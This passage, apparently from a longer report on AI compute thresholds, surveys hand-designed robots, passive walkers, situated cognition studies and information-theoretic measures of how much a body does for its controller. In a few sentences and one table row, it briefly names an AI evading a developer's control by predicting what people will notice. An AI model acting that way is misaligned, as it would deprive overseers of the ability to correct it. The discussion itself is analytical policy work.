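Herbert's computer consisted of 24 slow 8-bit processors. The laser system produced an image of 256 × 32 distance measurements every second, and four of the processors could each spend about 30 instructions on each measurement:

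256 × 32 × 30 × 4 ≈ 980,000 instructions per second

An H100 training chip's peak speed is about a billion times higher than the 8-bit processor's. This ratio understates the difference, because one instruction on an 8-bit processor usually does less than one floating-point operation.

Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, could walk on more kinds of ground as layers were added to its controller. The lowest layers made it stand and then walk without sensors. Further layers used force measurements to adjust the legs to rough ground and lift them over obstacles, and whiskers at the front helped it detect obstacles earlier. The top layers used heat sensors to make it follow a person. No part of the controller held a model of the whole body, or even of a whole leg. Brooks (1989) reported in *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* that the robot's behaviour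 became better and more varied as he extended the network.

These robots used no training compute, because people designed their controllers by hand. Someone had to discover that a stationary wheel reliably indicates that the arm can start moving, and no count of operations includes that discovery. Brooks similarly describes animals' built-in skills as the result of evolution, a very long-term form of learning. A simple controller may therefore have taken a great deal of work to find, but that work would not make it subject to a compute threshold. Once someone has found the design, copying it takes almost no work.

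### Walking with little or no control

A walking machine can rely on its own body in the way that Herbert relied on the can and the desk. The aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer studied toys that walk down a ramp without a motor. In McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, the explanation begins with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls downhill on its spokes. Whenever a new spoke hits the ground, the wheel keeps only a fraction η of its speed:

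η = 1 − (1 − cos 2α) / (1 + r²)

Here 2α is the angle between neighbouring spokes, and r measures how far the wheel's mass lies from the hub, as a fraction of spoke length. With α = 0.3 radians, typical of a human stride, and r = 0.5, η is 0.86, so the wheel loses 14% of its speed at each impact. The slope speeds it up again before the next one.

This makes the speed correct itself without a sensor or controller. The slope supplies the same energy on every step, but a faster wheel loses more energy on impact. A wheel going too fast therefore slows down, and one going too slowly speeds up. A small error in speed is multiplied by η², or about 0.74, with each step, so a wheel that starts 10% too fast is only about 2% too fast after five steps.

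McGeer's machine had stiff legs, curved feet and a hinge at the hip. While one leg supported it, the other swung forward like a pendulum and reached the ground in time for the next step. After a push by hand at the top of a ramp, it settled into a steady walk within a few steps. It walked at 0.46 metres per second on a 2.5% slope. Gravity and inertia produced the whole walking pattern, though small motors lifted the feet clear of the ground. The motors used about 3 joules per step, some 15 times the energy used by the walking itself.

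The gait adapted to a range of gentle slopes, but the calculations showed it becoming unstable on slopes below 0.8%, and a little friction in the hip was enough to eliminate the gait. Moving the legs' centre of mass by a few millimetres noticeably changed how the machine behaved when McGeer started it by hand. Many designs could tolerate an error of only a few percent in the starting speed of the supporting leg. While walking, a typical machine could withstand about a quarter of the shove needed to topple it when it stood still with its legs locked.

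Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built an unpowered walker with knees and swinging arms that could move in three dimensions. It weighed 4.8 kg and walked down a 3.1° slope at about half a metre per second, using 1.3 watts, all of it from gravity. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presented three robots, built at Cornell University, Delft University of Technology and MIT, that replaced the slope with a motor and walked on level ground.

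The Cornell robot had an unpowered hip and freely swinging lower legs. When a switch under one foot detected that it was about to land, a spring pushed the other foot against the ground, and a small motor then rewound the spring. The program that timed these actions had 68 lines of code. The processor received about 20 bits of information per step, only about seven of which concerned the ground. The Delft robot had air-powered muscles at the hip and ran about 30 lines of code. It took one measurement per step, to detect when a foot landed.

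Engineers compare the energy use of walking machines by dividing the energy used by the weight and the distance:

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance travelled)

The Cornell robot drew 11 watts and had a cost of transport of 0.2. According to Scientific American, that is about the same as for a walking person, whereas Honda's humanoid robot Asimo needed about ten times as much energy as a person. Asimo's computer constantly controlled the angle of every joint, so its motors often worked against the natural swing of its limbs. But Asimo could also stand on one leg and shake hands, while the Cornell robot could only walk forward.

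The three robots in the 2005 paper differed greatly from one another:

| Robot | Controller | Cost of transport | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 68 lines of code | 0.2 | About 30% of starts succeeded at best; uneven ground caused falls |
| Delft | About 30 lines of code | 5.3 | Most starts by an experienced person succeeded; floor irregularities caused occasional falls |
| MIT | Learned, running 200 times a second | 10.5 | Recovered from most disturbances and adapted to different floors |

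Simple control did not guarantee low energy use. The Delft robot wasted most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot was a light, slow machine carrying a powerful computer. The MIT robot was the most adaptable of the three, and learned to stabilise its walk in minutes by trial and error on the real machine. Ten minutes on its 700 MHz processor, at one arithmetic operation per clock cycle, would be about 4 × 10^11 operations. The European threshold of 10^25 is more than 20 trillion times higher.

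Learning took so little computation because the robot's body already produced much of the walking motion. Before adding power, the builders had adjusted the shape of its feet in simulation until it walked smoothly down slopes. The learning program then only had to find a simple rule for moving the ankles. Collins and colleagues say that building good downhill walkers took by far the largest part of their effort.

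### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that such robots worked but doubted that the method would extend to most of what people do. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) challenges Brooks's view that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts. In Kirsh's sense, an agent with the concept of a dog can do more than react to one. It can recognise a dog from different angles, infer that it would feel pain and think about a dog that is not there.

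According to Kirsh, an agent can do without concepts under two conditions. Cues visible from where it stands must be enough to determine a good next action, and that action must not lead into a trap that only looking ahead would have revealed. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at it or trying it, and a correctly placed piece never makes a later one impossible to place. The puzzle may be visually demanding, but it requires little reasoning.

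Other tasks do not meet these conditions. Dealing with other people often requires predicting what they will do. Taking precautions means responding to events that no sensor can yet detect, and following a recipe or accepting advice means applying another person's description to one's own situation. Kirsh adds problem-solving, such as working out how much paper is needed to wrap a parcel, and creative activities, such as much of language. Even making tea for guests involves both kinds of activity, because pouring and stirring can follow immediate cues, but the host must first work out how many cups to put out and whether they will fit on the tray.

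His objection about learning applies to robots like Herbert. Suppose a robot recognises a drink can by a red streak and a shiny circular surface. That skill will not help it pick up a coffee cup. The designer can add a layer for cups, then others for glasses and jugs, but the robot never acquires the general idea of a container. An agent that represents what these objects have in common can transfer its skill to a new object.

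Brooks gave a general answer to such objections in 1990, without naming Kirsh. He said critics kept pointing to a task his robots could not do and concluding that the whole approach had failed. He replied that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that an elephant is intelligent even though it does not play chess. He also argued that because evolution took some three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while writing and expert knowledge appeared within the last few thousand, reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move around and react.

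The evolutionary argument is weak. The time evolution took may show that perception and movement are hard to develop, but it does not show that more of the same mechanism will produce reasoning. Kirsh interprets the same history differently, arguing that human abilities grew quickly because language let people store precise knowledge and pass it on.

Brooks had a better reply in Toto, a robot that built maps. As Toto moved along walls and corridors, it assigned a small program to each landmark and linked the programs for neighbouring places. A person pressed a button to choose a goal, and a signal spread from the goal through the links to guide Toto there. Toto could head for a place beyond the range of its sensors, something Kirsh said purely reactive agents could not do, but it did so by storing information about the world. Toto supports Brooks's claim that a robot can manage without a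 central map, but it does not refute Kirsh's main point that some tasks require internal representations.

Brooks listed problems that his approach had yet to solve, including how to get more than a dozen behaviours to work together and how to automate the construction of new ones.

Later robots combined the two views. By the late 1990s, a common design had a fast reactive layer at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a layer between them that chose which behaviours to run. Household robots developed in a similar way. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, sold the first Roomba vacuum cleaners in 2002. They had no map of the house but cleaned floors well enough by bumping into furniture and turning. In 2015 the company introduced a model that built a map, which let it keep track of where it had been.

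The systems that now take advice, write and make plans are mostly large language models. They did not come from adding reflexes to insect-like robots, which supports Kirsh. Programmers also did not give them written symbols and rules, as much of the older AI research had tried to do. This is compatible with Kirsh's view, since he allowed that a system might have concepts without internal parts that look like symbols.

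### Competence within a niche

Each robot was competent within a niche, meaning the range of conditions its design relied on. McGeer's walker relied on a gentle slope and a hard surface, and Herbert relied on cans standing where its arm could reach them. The controller could be simple because the designer left out everything the niche made unnecessary. Outside the niche, these omissions cause failures. How much this limits what a machine can do in the world depends on how common its niche is.

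An unpowered walking robot can walk in very few places, because it needs an even ramp with the right slope and such ramps are rare. The Cornell group got a robot to walk on level floors, which nearly every building has, by adding a small motor, some springs and 68 lines of code. Neither the unpowered walker nor the powered one used any training compute.

Level floors are common because people build them, which suggests that people can also expand a limited machine's niche by changing its surroundings. A criminal can also choose a target where the machine already works, so an average success rate across all possible settings could badly understate the danger. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. At the Cornell robot's best success rate of 30%, seven independent starts would give about a 92% chance of at least one success. Low reliability is therefore weak protection where a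 failed attempt does the attacker little harm and goes unnoticed, though it is much better protection where the first failure raises an alarm.

None of these robots could cause harm on the scale that the American state laws address. Those harms also involve many of the activities on Kirsh's list. For example, giving expert help with a biological weapon requires answering questions and solving problems, and evading a developer's control probably requires predicting what people will do.

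Yet Kirsh's argument does not show that such abilities need much training. He sorts tasks by whether they need concepts, not by how much compute they need. The expert systems he mentions reasoned with explicit rules that people had written, so they also used no training compute, and they were useful only in the subjects those rules covered. Together with the robots, they suggest that a designer can often do without training compute by narrowing the range of situations a system has to handle. A low-compute system would then be dangerous only if that narrow range included something worth attacking.

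Such a range could consist of software. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks that operating systems and databases are also real environments for studying complete agents. A program that acts on an operating system and reads the results is coupled to its surroundings much as Herbert was. But a program tuned to one version of an operating system can run under almost the same conditions on every computer with that version, while a robot tuned to one office will have to work around a different arrangement of desks in the next.

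## How people let their surroundings do part of the thinking

Brooks's robots relied on their surroundings because their controllers could do little alone. People can remember, imagine and plan, but they also use the objects around them to do parts of mental tasks. Someone multiplying two long numbers writes down the intermediate results, and a Scrabble player shuffles the tiles to find words. Researchers in situated cognition study how thinking depends on tools, bodies and places. Their work bears mainly on whether the same controller can do more in one setting than in another.

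### Rotating pieces in Tetris

In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen. The player can move a piece left or right, rotate it by 90° or drop it. Complete rows disappear, and the game ends when incomplete ones fill the screen. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, chose Tetris because it leaves little time for wasted moves. Every move also takes the piece closer to its final position or further away, so a researcher can identify the moves that don't bring it closer.

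They recorded the timing of every keystroke and the state of the game. They also tested some players on recognising rotated shapes, and wrote a game-playing program that finished its plan before it moved. An earlier paper, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1992), mentions data from more than 30 people playing six games.

A Tetris player who planned first would rotate each piece only as far as necessary. A piece with four orientations appears in a random one, and if it is equally likely to end up in any of them, it needs 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns, for an average of 1.5. Real players turned their pieces more than that, and sometimes started before they could have known where the piece should go. Kirsh and Maglio concluded that players rotated pieces partly to help themselves decide. They call an action "epistemic" if its main purpose is to make thinking faster, easier or more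 reliable, and "pragmatic" if its main purpose is to bring the player physically closer to the goal.

Kirsh and Maglio attribute the extra turns to the speed of rotating a piece on the screen. A player could rotate it by 90° in as little as 100 milliseconds, plus perhaps 200 to choose the button. They estimated that the same rotation takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head.

The mental estimate is the weak part of the comparison. It comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. The test timed the whole judgement, including looking at the shapes and pressing a button. In the published graph, the average times rise with the angle in roughly a straight line, and all lie between about 0.6 and 1.3 seconds for angles from 0° to 180°. An extra 90° of rotation therefore added at most about 350 milliseconds, not much more than the 300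 milliseconds for pressing the button. Rotating on the screen may still spare the player the effort of holding an image in mind, but the headline figures probably overstate how much time it saves.

Other evidence does not depend on that estimate. Pieces entered the screen gradually, and rotating one early could reveal its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to rotate early when the visible part and its column matched several possible pieces. Before about 1% of drops, players moved the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count columns. Intermediate players usually dropped pieces from about 13 squares up, but after this check they dropped them from about 19, where the column was harder to judge by eye. Moving to the wall took the piece away from its destination, so the move is hard to explain except as a way of checking.

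It is less clear whether better players do this more. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, followed two beginners for about 20 hours each. For the one they reported in detail, the share of pieces with extra rotations rose from 4% to 7%. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 173 games by 59 players with a much wider range of skill and found the opposite. On their most lenient measures, such moves became more common as beginners improved, then declined among the strongest players. Their version of the game showed each piece whole from the start, so there were no early rotations to count. They also admit that a player who changes plans can look like one who is checking.

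The larger study is more convincing about experts, and its result makes sense if practice speeds up mental rotation while rotating with the button takes as long as before. A tool would then help most when its user is still slow at the task. If the same were true of AI, tools would narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models, but only tests on models can show whether they do.

### How a cockpit "remembers" its speeds

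Airliners have wings shaped for fast flight. To land, the crew extends slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back of the wing that let it support the aircraft at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed, the wing is closer to a sudden loss of lift, which can be fatal near the ground. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 keep track of these speeds. He had observed more than 100 flights from airline cockpits. His account is a simplified description of standard procedure rather than an experiment.

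About half an hour before landing, while the crew has time to spare, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display and turns to the matching card in a booklet. For 121,600 pounds, that is the 122,000-pound card. It gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15°, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40°. The pilots slide small markers called speed bugs to these four speeds on the edge of each airspeed dial. One pilot reads the speeds aloud and the other repeats them, and the card stays where both can see it.

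As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches the next bug. The pilot flying calls for a new flap setting, and the other checks the speed and moves the lever. Neither has to recall the number 177 or compare it with another number. On the final approach, another marker shows the target speed. Its base covers about ten knots of the dial, so if the needle points anywhere on the base, the speed is within five knots of the target. Pilots found this use themselves. An engineer who worked on a similar dial for Boeing told Hutchins that the specification did not say how wide the base should be.

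Hutchins argues that speed bugs replace the task of remembering and comparing numbers with the easier one of seeing whether two marks are close together, without improving anyone's memory. A bug also keeps its position through interruptions that might make a pilot forget, so he treats the whole cockpit, including both pilots, as the system that remembers.

The pilots still have to read the card, know which flap setting goes with each bug and understand what to do when a colleague says "five knots fast". An untrained person would gain almost nothing from the markers. The Tetris players likewise had to recognise a good fit when they saw the rotated piece. The two studies support the claim that a fixed mind can do more in a helpful setting, but they provide little evidence about how simple that mind could be, because every participant had a human brain and years of learning.

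### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) draw a bolder conclusion from such cases in *The extended mind*. They imagine Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake and everything else had been the same, he would have walked to 51st Street.

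Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to Tetris. They imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates images as fast as the game's rotate button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers ask why the button's work should count differently just because it happens outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers do not count every useful object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this condition is needed. A guidebook that he consulted once would not qualify. Someone could take Otto's notebook away, but that does not rule it out, because Inga can also lose access to her memories when she is drunk or asleep.

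In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of a mind from the fact that it is connected to one. They open with a joke that, by his reasoning, a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. A nerve, for example, makes a muscle contract but is not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa think a process is cognitive because of its own nature. They propose that it must involve states with meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook have meaning only by convention. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they allowed that thinking could extend beyond the body, but said that nobody had shown that it does.

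Adams and Aizawa are right that a connection alone does not make one thing part of another. But Clark and Chalmers also rely on the role the notebook plays, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to use words such as "belief" and "cognitive".

### Removing the resource

A regulator can leave that disagreement to philosophers. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external component makes the system less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. Adams and Aizawa can accept this without giving up their view, because a muscle also stops working properly when a surgeon cuts its nerve. Oversight is concerned with what a person or model can do with the resources available, so the useful quantity is the size of the drop:

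contribution of the resource = performance with it − performance without it

A tester must compare the same person or model with and without the resource. Suppose, with invented figures, that Otto finds the right address on 95% of trips with his notebook and 20% without it. The notebook adds 75 percentage points. If Inga finds the address on 97% of trips with the same kind of notebook and 95% without it, the notebook adds only 2. Each result applies to a particular user with a particular resource, so a tester cannot assume it holds for another user.

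The drop also doesn't measure how much of Otto's success is due to the notebook. If he kept the notebook but lost the ability to read, his score would presumably also fall to 20%. The two drops add up to 150 percentage points, more than his original score of 95%, because he needs both the notebook and the ability to read it, and he loses the same successes whichever one is removed.

Backups can make a resource look unimportant. Hutchins calls the cockpit "surprisingly redundant", because the crew can find the same speeds on the card and on both dials. Suppose a crew has three independent sources, each wrong or missing 10% of the time, and needs only one good one. All three fail together in 0.1³ of cases, or 0.1%. Removing one source raises the failure rate to just 1%, while removing all three leaves the crew with only their memories. A tester who removed one source at a time would conclude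 that none of them mattered much, so testers should also remove sources in groups.

Pilots without speed bugs could memorise the speeds and read the numbers on the dial, and they would probably get better at this with practice. Testing them right after removing the bugs may therefore overstate the lasting loss in performance.

A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a system could become has to test it with the resources that users could add later. Testing a language model without the notes and tools people can easily give it would be like judging Otto without his notebook.

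### Absent, hypothetical and abstract things

Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio had argued four years before the paper on Otto that robots such as Brooks's worked only on problems where something present in the environment could guide each action. They called other problems "representation-hungry", because solving them seems to require something inside the system that stands in for what it is dealing with.

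Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, explains Clark and Toribio's two conditions for a representation-hungry problem, either of which is enough. The thing the system has to respond to may be absent, meaning that it sends the system no signal. A person buying coffee beans for tomorrow's breakfast is acting on something that does not exist yet, and hypothetical events are absent in the same way. Or the thing may be abstract, meaning that its signals are too varied to follow directly. The pope's ring and robes both belong to the pope, but they look nothing alike. Clark and Toribio also mention monkeys that avoid fighting any rival they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she may come to the rival's aid. They do this long after the grooming has ended, so nothing they can see at the time explains their caution.

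This resembles Kirsh's objection of 1991, but Clark and Toribio offered it as a challenge that evidence could meet, and they allowed that somebody might one day explain such behaviour without internal representations. Facchin, who doubts that minds contain representations at all, replies that the challenge wrongly assumes that the environment usually lacks the necessary information. Otto's notebook lends this reply some support, since the museum is out of sight but its address is on the page. Otto still has to understand the address and connect it with a place he cannot see, but he does not have to have worked out the address himself. A system that can follow notes may similarly benefit from reasoning that it could not do itself.

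Clark and Toribio were not writing about dangerous technology, so applying their distinction to harm is a matter of inference. Most kinds of harm involve some steps that present signals can guide and others that they cannot:

| Kind of harm | Steps that present signals can guide | Steps that need reasoning about absent, hypothetical or abstract things |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack by a machine | Following a visible moving object | Identifying people by their role; anticipating a defence |
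| Cyberattack | Trying a known method on many computers and reading the responses | Planning around parts of a network that are still hidden |
| Fraud | Sending the same message to many people | Maintaining a false story that fits what one victim believes |
| Expert help with a biological weapon | Few | Predicting results; explaining a failure from a description |
| Evading a developer's control | Few, unless the controls are already weak | Predicting what people will notice and how they will respond |

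A system that reasons poorly is more likely to cause harm through the steps in the middle column, where speed and repetition can make up for a lack of foresight. The harms named in the American state laws depend more on the steps in the right-hand column, although cyberattacks depend on both. The table, like Kirsh's list, does not show how much training compute such reasoning requires.

The surroundings can also let a model observe something it would otherwise have to work out. In the earlier example of the network break-in, software returned the result of each command, so the model did not have to imagine parts of the network it had not yet reached.

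## Measuring how much of a behaviour the controller supplies

Removing Otto's notebook does not show how much the notebook and its reader each contribute to his behaviour. Some roboticists have tried to measure such contributions with information theory, the mathematics of how much one signal reveals about another. They use the term morphological computation for what a body and its environment do to produce behaviour that the controller would otherwise have to produce. If anyone could express this contribution in FLOP, a regulator could add it to a model's training compute before applying a threshold, and so account for coupling.

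One reason to measure how much of a behaviour the controller supplies is biological. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) points out that the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. An animal whose body does part of the work can manage with a smaller brain that uses less energy.

### The sensorimotor loop

Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, draw the loop between a robot and its surroundings as a diagram in which each arrow stands for a cause:

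W → S → C → A → W′

W → W′

W is the state of the world, which includes the robot's body and its environment. S is the signal from the sensors, C is the state of the controller, and A is the command the controller sends to the motors. W′ is the state of the world one time step later. The first line shows the path through the controller, and the second shows the path that bypasses it, which exists because the world's present state affects its next state whatever the controller does.

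For a thermostat, W is the temperature of the room, S the reading, C the state of the switch and A the signal that turns the heating on or off. The direct arrow from W to W′ means that a warm room will still be fairly warm a minute later, even if the heating has just gone off. Counting the body as part of the world suits the question about compute thresholds, because they also separate the trained model from everything attached to it.

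To compare the two paths, Zahedi and Ay need a measure of influence. They start from entropy, which is the average uncertainty about something, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible value of X. If an object is equally likely to be in any of 8 places, the entropy is 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining places will find it. If the object is in one place 90% of the time and in another 10% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing the likelier place will usually be right.

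Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If a sensor reports which half of the row of 8 places contains the object, the object could be in any of 4 places. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information between the object's place and the sensor's report is 1 bit.

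### Two measures that can disagree

Zahedi and Ay propose two measures of morphological computation. They define them as distances between probability distributions, and Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, give the same measures in terms of mutual information:

MC_W = I(W′;W|A) / log|W|

MC_A = 1 − I(W′;A|W) / log|W|

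The vertical bar means "given", and |W| is the number of possible world states. Dividing by the logarithm of |W| keeps both measures between 0 and 1.

MC_W measures how much better an observer who knows the robot's last command can predict the world's next state after also learning the world's last state. For MC_A, the observer knows the last state first, and the score is lower the more the prediction improves on learning the command.

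A lamp makes the differences easy to see. Suppose that it is on half the time and that a controller picks one of two commands at random:

| Lamp | MC_W | MC_A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary switch: the command sets the lamp on or off | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnected switch: the lamp stays as it was | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty lamp: it goes on or off at random | 0 | 1 |
| Push-button: one command reverses the lamp, the other leaves it alone | 1 | 0 |

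The measures agree about the ordinary switch and the disconnected one. They disagree about the faulty lamp because neither the command nor the last state influences it, and MC_A treats a lack of influence by the controller as a contribution by the world. With the push-button, the command and the lamp's last state together determine the lamp's next state, but neither is enough to predict it alone.

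Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh split MC_W into information that only the previous state provides and information that appears only when the state and the command are combined. They propose counting only the first part, so that the push-button lamp would score 0.

The measures also disagree if a controller copies its sensor reading. The command and the state of the world then carry the same information, so neither adds anything to the other, and MC_W is 0 while MC_A is 1. Zahedi and Ay illustrate this with an imaginary vehicle devised by Valentino Braitenberg. Crossed wires connect its two light sensors directly to its two motors, which is enough to steer it towards or away from a light. If the wires count as its controller, the controller determines the movement and 0 seems right, but if they count as part of its body, there is hardly any controller left and 1 seems right.

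Zahedi and Ay do not settle which is correct. A similar difficulty would arise with AI systems, because a developer can move a fixed rule from the trained model into the surrounding software. This could change the system's score without changing its behaviour.

They also tried versions of the measures that use only sensor readings, since nobody can record the full state of a real robot's world. A simulated controller had to keep a frictionless pendulum turning at about one revolution per second. In one setting, it corrected the speed 100 times a second. In another, it acted only when the speed was far from the target, and it stopped after about two seconds because inertia kept the pendulum turning. The measures based on the world's influence rose from nearly 0 in the first setting to about 0.54 in the second, their highest value in the experiment. The measures based on the command's influence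 were close to 1 in both settings, so they failed to distinguish constant control from almost none.

### Hopping with muscles and motors

Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, applied the idea to a simulation closer to a real body, a mass hopping on one leg. They tested three sources of force for the leg. The first was a realistic muscle, whose force depended on its length and contraction speed. The second was a simplified muscle, whose force varied linearly with speed and did not depend on length. The third was an electric motor that followed the recorded path of the realistic muscle's hops. They tuned all three to reach the same height, though the motor lifted only 0.68 kg and the muscles 80 kg.

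They reported MC_W in bits, without scaling it to 1. MC_A was no use to them, because these controllers involved no randomness and it would have given each hopper the maximum score. They replaced it with a measure of how complex the behaviour is compared with its control:

MC_MI = I(W′;W) − I(A;S)

The first term is high when the hopper's states are varied but predictable from one moment to the next. The second is high when the controller's commands are varied and depend closely on its sensors.

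| Leg | MC_W | MC_MI |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic muscle | 7.219 bits | 7.310 bits |
| Simplified muscle | 4.975 bits | 5.153 bits |
| Electric motor | 4.960 bits | 4.990 bits |

The realistic muscle scored about 45% higher on MC_W than the motor. The simplified muscle scored barely higher than the motor, so most of the realistic muscle's advantage must come from the features that the simplification removed.

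The scores also changed within each hop. All three hoppers scored the same for most of their time in the air, when only gravity and momentum affect the motion. The motor and the simplified muscle scored highest in the air, while the realistic muscle scored highest on the ground, when it was most contracted. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues conclude that morphological computation belongs to a particular behaviour in a particular state rather than to the body itself. This is a problem for any regulator who wants to give each type of robot a fixed score.

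The number of bits also depends on how finely the researchers divide the measurements. Here they divided each variable into 300 steps, after finding that the results were most stable above 100. Different measures can also make the same advantage look very different. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues cite earlier work in which muscles reduced the information needed to control hopping by a factor of about 20 compared with a motor. Both results favour the muscle, but "45% more" and "20 times less" measure different things, and neither measures the amount of computation saved.

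### What a funnel saves the controller

A result from control theory puts a limit on how much information a controller must gather. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat control as reducing uncertainty about the state of a system. A thermostat, for example, turns a wide range of possible temperatures into a narrow one. They compare feedback control, in which commands depend on what the sensors report, with blind control, in which they do not. Their bound is:

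ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the uncertainty that a feedback controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that blind control can remove. I(X;C) is the information that the controller gathers about the system's state. Each bit it gathers lets it remove at most one additional bit of uncertainty beyond ΔH_open.

Suppose a ball has dropped into one of 8 slots in a row, each equally likely, and a machine has to deliver it to a cup. The machine can only slide the row sideways. If it slides the row by a fixed distance, the ball could still be in any of 8 places, so blind control removes none of the uncertainty about the ball's position. To get the ball over the cup every time, the machine needs 3 bits of information about which slot the ball is in.

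Now an engineer fits a funnel that leads the first four slots to a left outlet and the other four to a right one. The ball can be in only two places, so the funnel has removed 2 of the 3 bits without any sensor. The machine has to find out only whether the ball is on the left or the right, which takes 1 bit, and slide the correct outlet over the cup:

3 bits removed = 2 bits from the funnel + 1 bit from the sensor

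With a single outlet directly above the cup, the funnel would remove all 3 bits and the machine would need no sensor.

The funnel works because it sends several starting places to the same end. Touchette and Lloyd call this a "many-to-one" transition in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, while sliding the row is one-to-one. They also give a simple proof of the bound. The information the controller gathers leaves fewer possibilities. Its command then acts on those exactly as a blind command would, so it can remove no more than the best blind control could remove from some starting set. Adding the two reductions gives the bound.

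Meeting the bound is necessary but does not guarantee success. A sensor that reported whether the ball had started in an odd or even slot would also provide 1 bit, but it would be useless with the two-outlet funnel, since each outlet collects balls from two odd slots and two even ones. The bound also covers only a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes clear. A thermostat acts repeatedly and needs a new reading each time.

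The footfalls that steady an unpowered walker's speed act as a funnel of this kind. In *Softness is Something You also Need! Why Compliance Helps Control*, Bonsignorio, Barletta and colleagues (2026) calculate that in the simplest model of such a walker, with legs 0.3 radians either side of vertical, each footfall multiplies the leg's speed by about 0.825. Any difference in speed shrinks by the same factor, which removes log₂(1/0.825), or about 0.28 bits, of uncertainty about the speed at every step.

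Zahedi and Ay warn against inferring too much from the fact that a controller gathers little information. An assembly-line robot may repeat a programmed path almost blindly, but its builders have designed it to cancel out any effects of its body. Its motors force the arm along the path, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound counts that force as blind control, just as it counts the funnel. A small I(X;C) therefore shows that the controller gathers little information, but not that a well-shaped body is the reason.

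### Whether a better body means a smaller controller

Researchers who study real and simulated robots have found that improving the body or the environment often doesn't let the controller shrink, although the funnel example suggests it would.

It can be hard to tell which body is better. Roboticists often assume that springy bodies make control easier. Bonsignorio and colleagues modelled a walker with a spring in its leg and found that, with the same limit on total energy, the leg could reach the same positions and speeds as a rigid one. The spring only made some of these states more common than others, and the average energy of the leg's main motion fell from half of the limit to a third. This change may make control easier, but counting the possible states would not detect it.

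Patterson (2026), in *Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory*, found that how much of a behaviour the controller supplies can depend on the task. He compared robot legs with a spring between motor and joint to stiffer legs with low gearing. When the ground pushed on an uncontrolled leg, the springy design's motion carried more information about the push. But when the leg had to press on the ground with a set force, the stiffer designs carried more information that was not already in the motor command. Patterson takes this to mean that the stiffer designs do more of the force-control task with the body.

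Even with a suitable body, a learner may need a more complex controller than an expert does. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, give the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. The child expects riding slowly to be easier, because most new skills are easier to practise slowly, and has to discover that a bicycle does much of the balancing itself when ridden faster.

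Langer and Ay tested the idea on simulated agents that had to move around a racetrack without getting stuck against the walls. Each agent had two wall sensors, a contact signal and a controller with two on-off nodes. Some had to learn to predict their next sensor readings, while others had direct access to accurate statistics about how the track responded to their moves. The researchers cut the connections between the two controller nodes in some agents of each kind.

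| Agent | Average share of time not stuck |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 7.95% |
| Learns to predict, nodes separate | 8.01% |
| Learns to predict, nodes connected | 15.21% |
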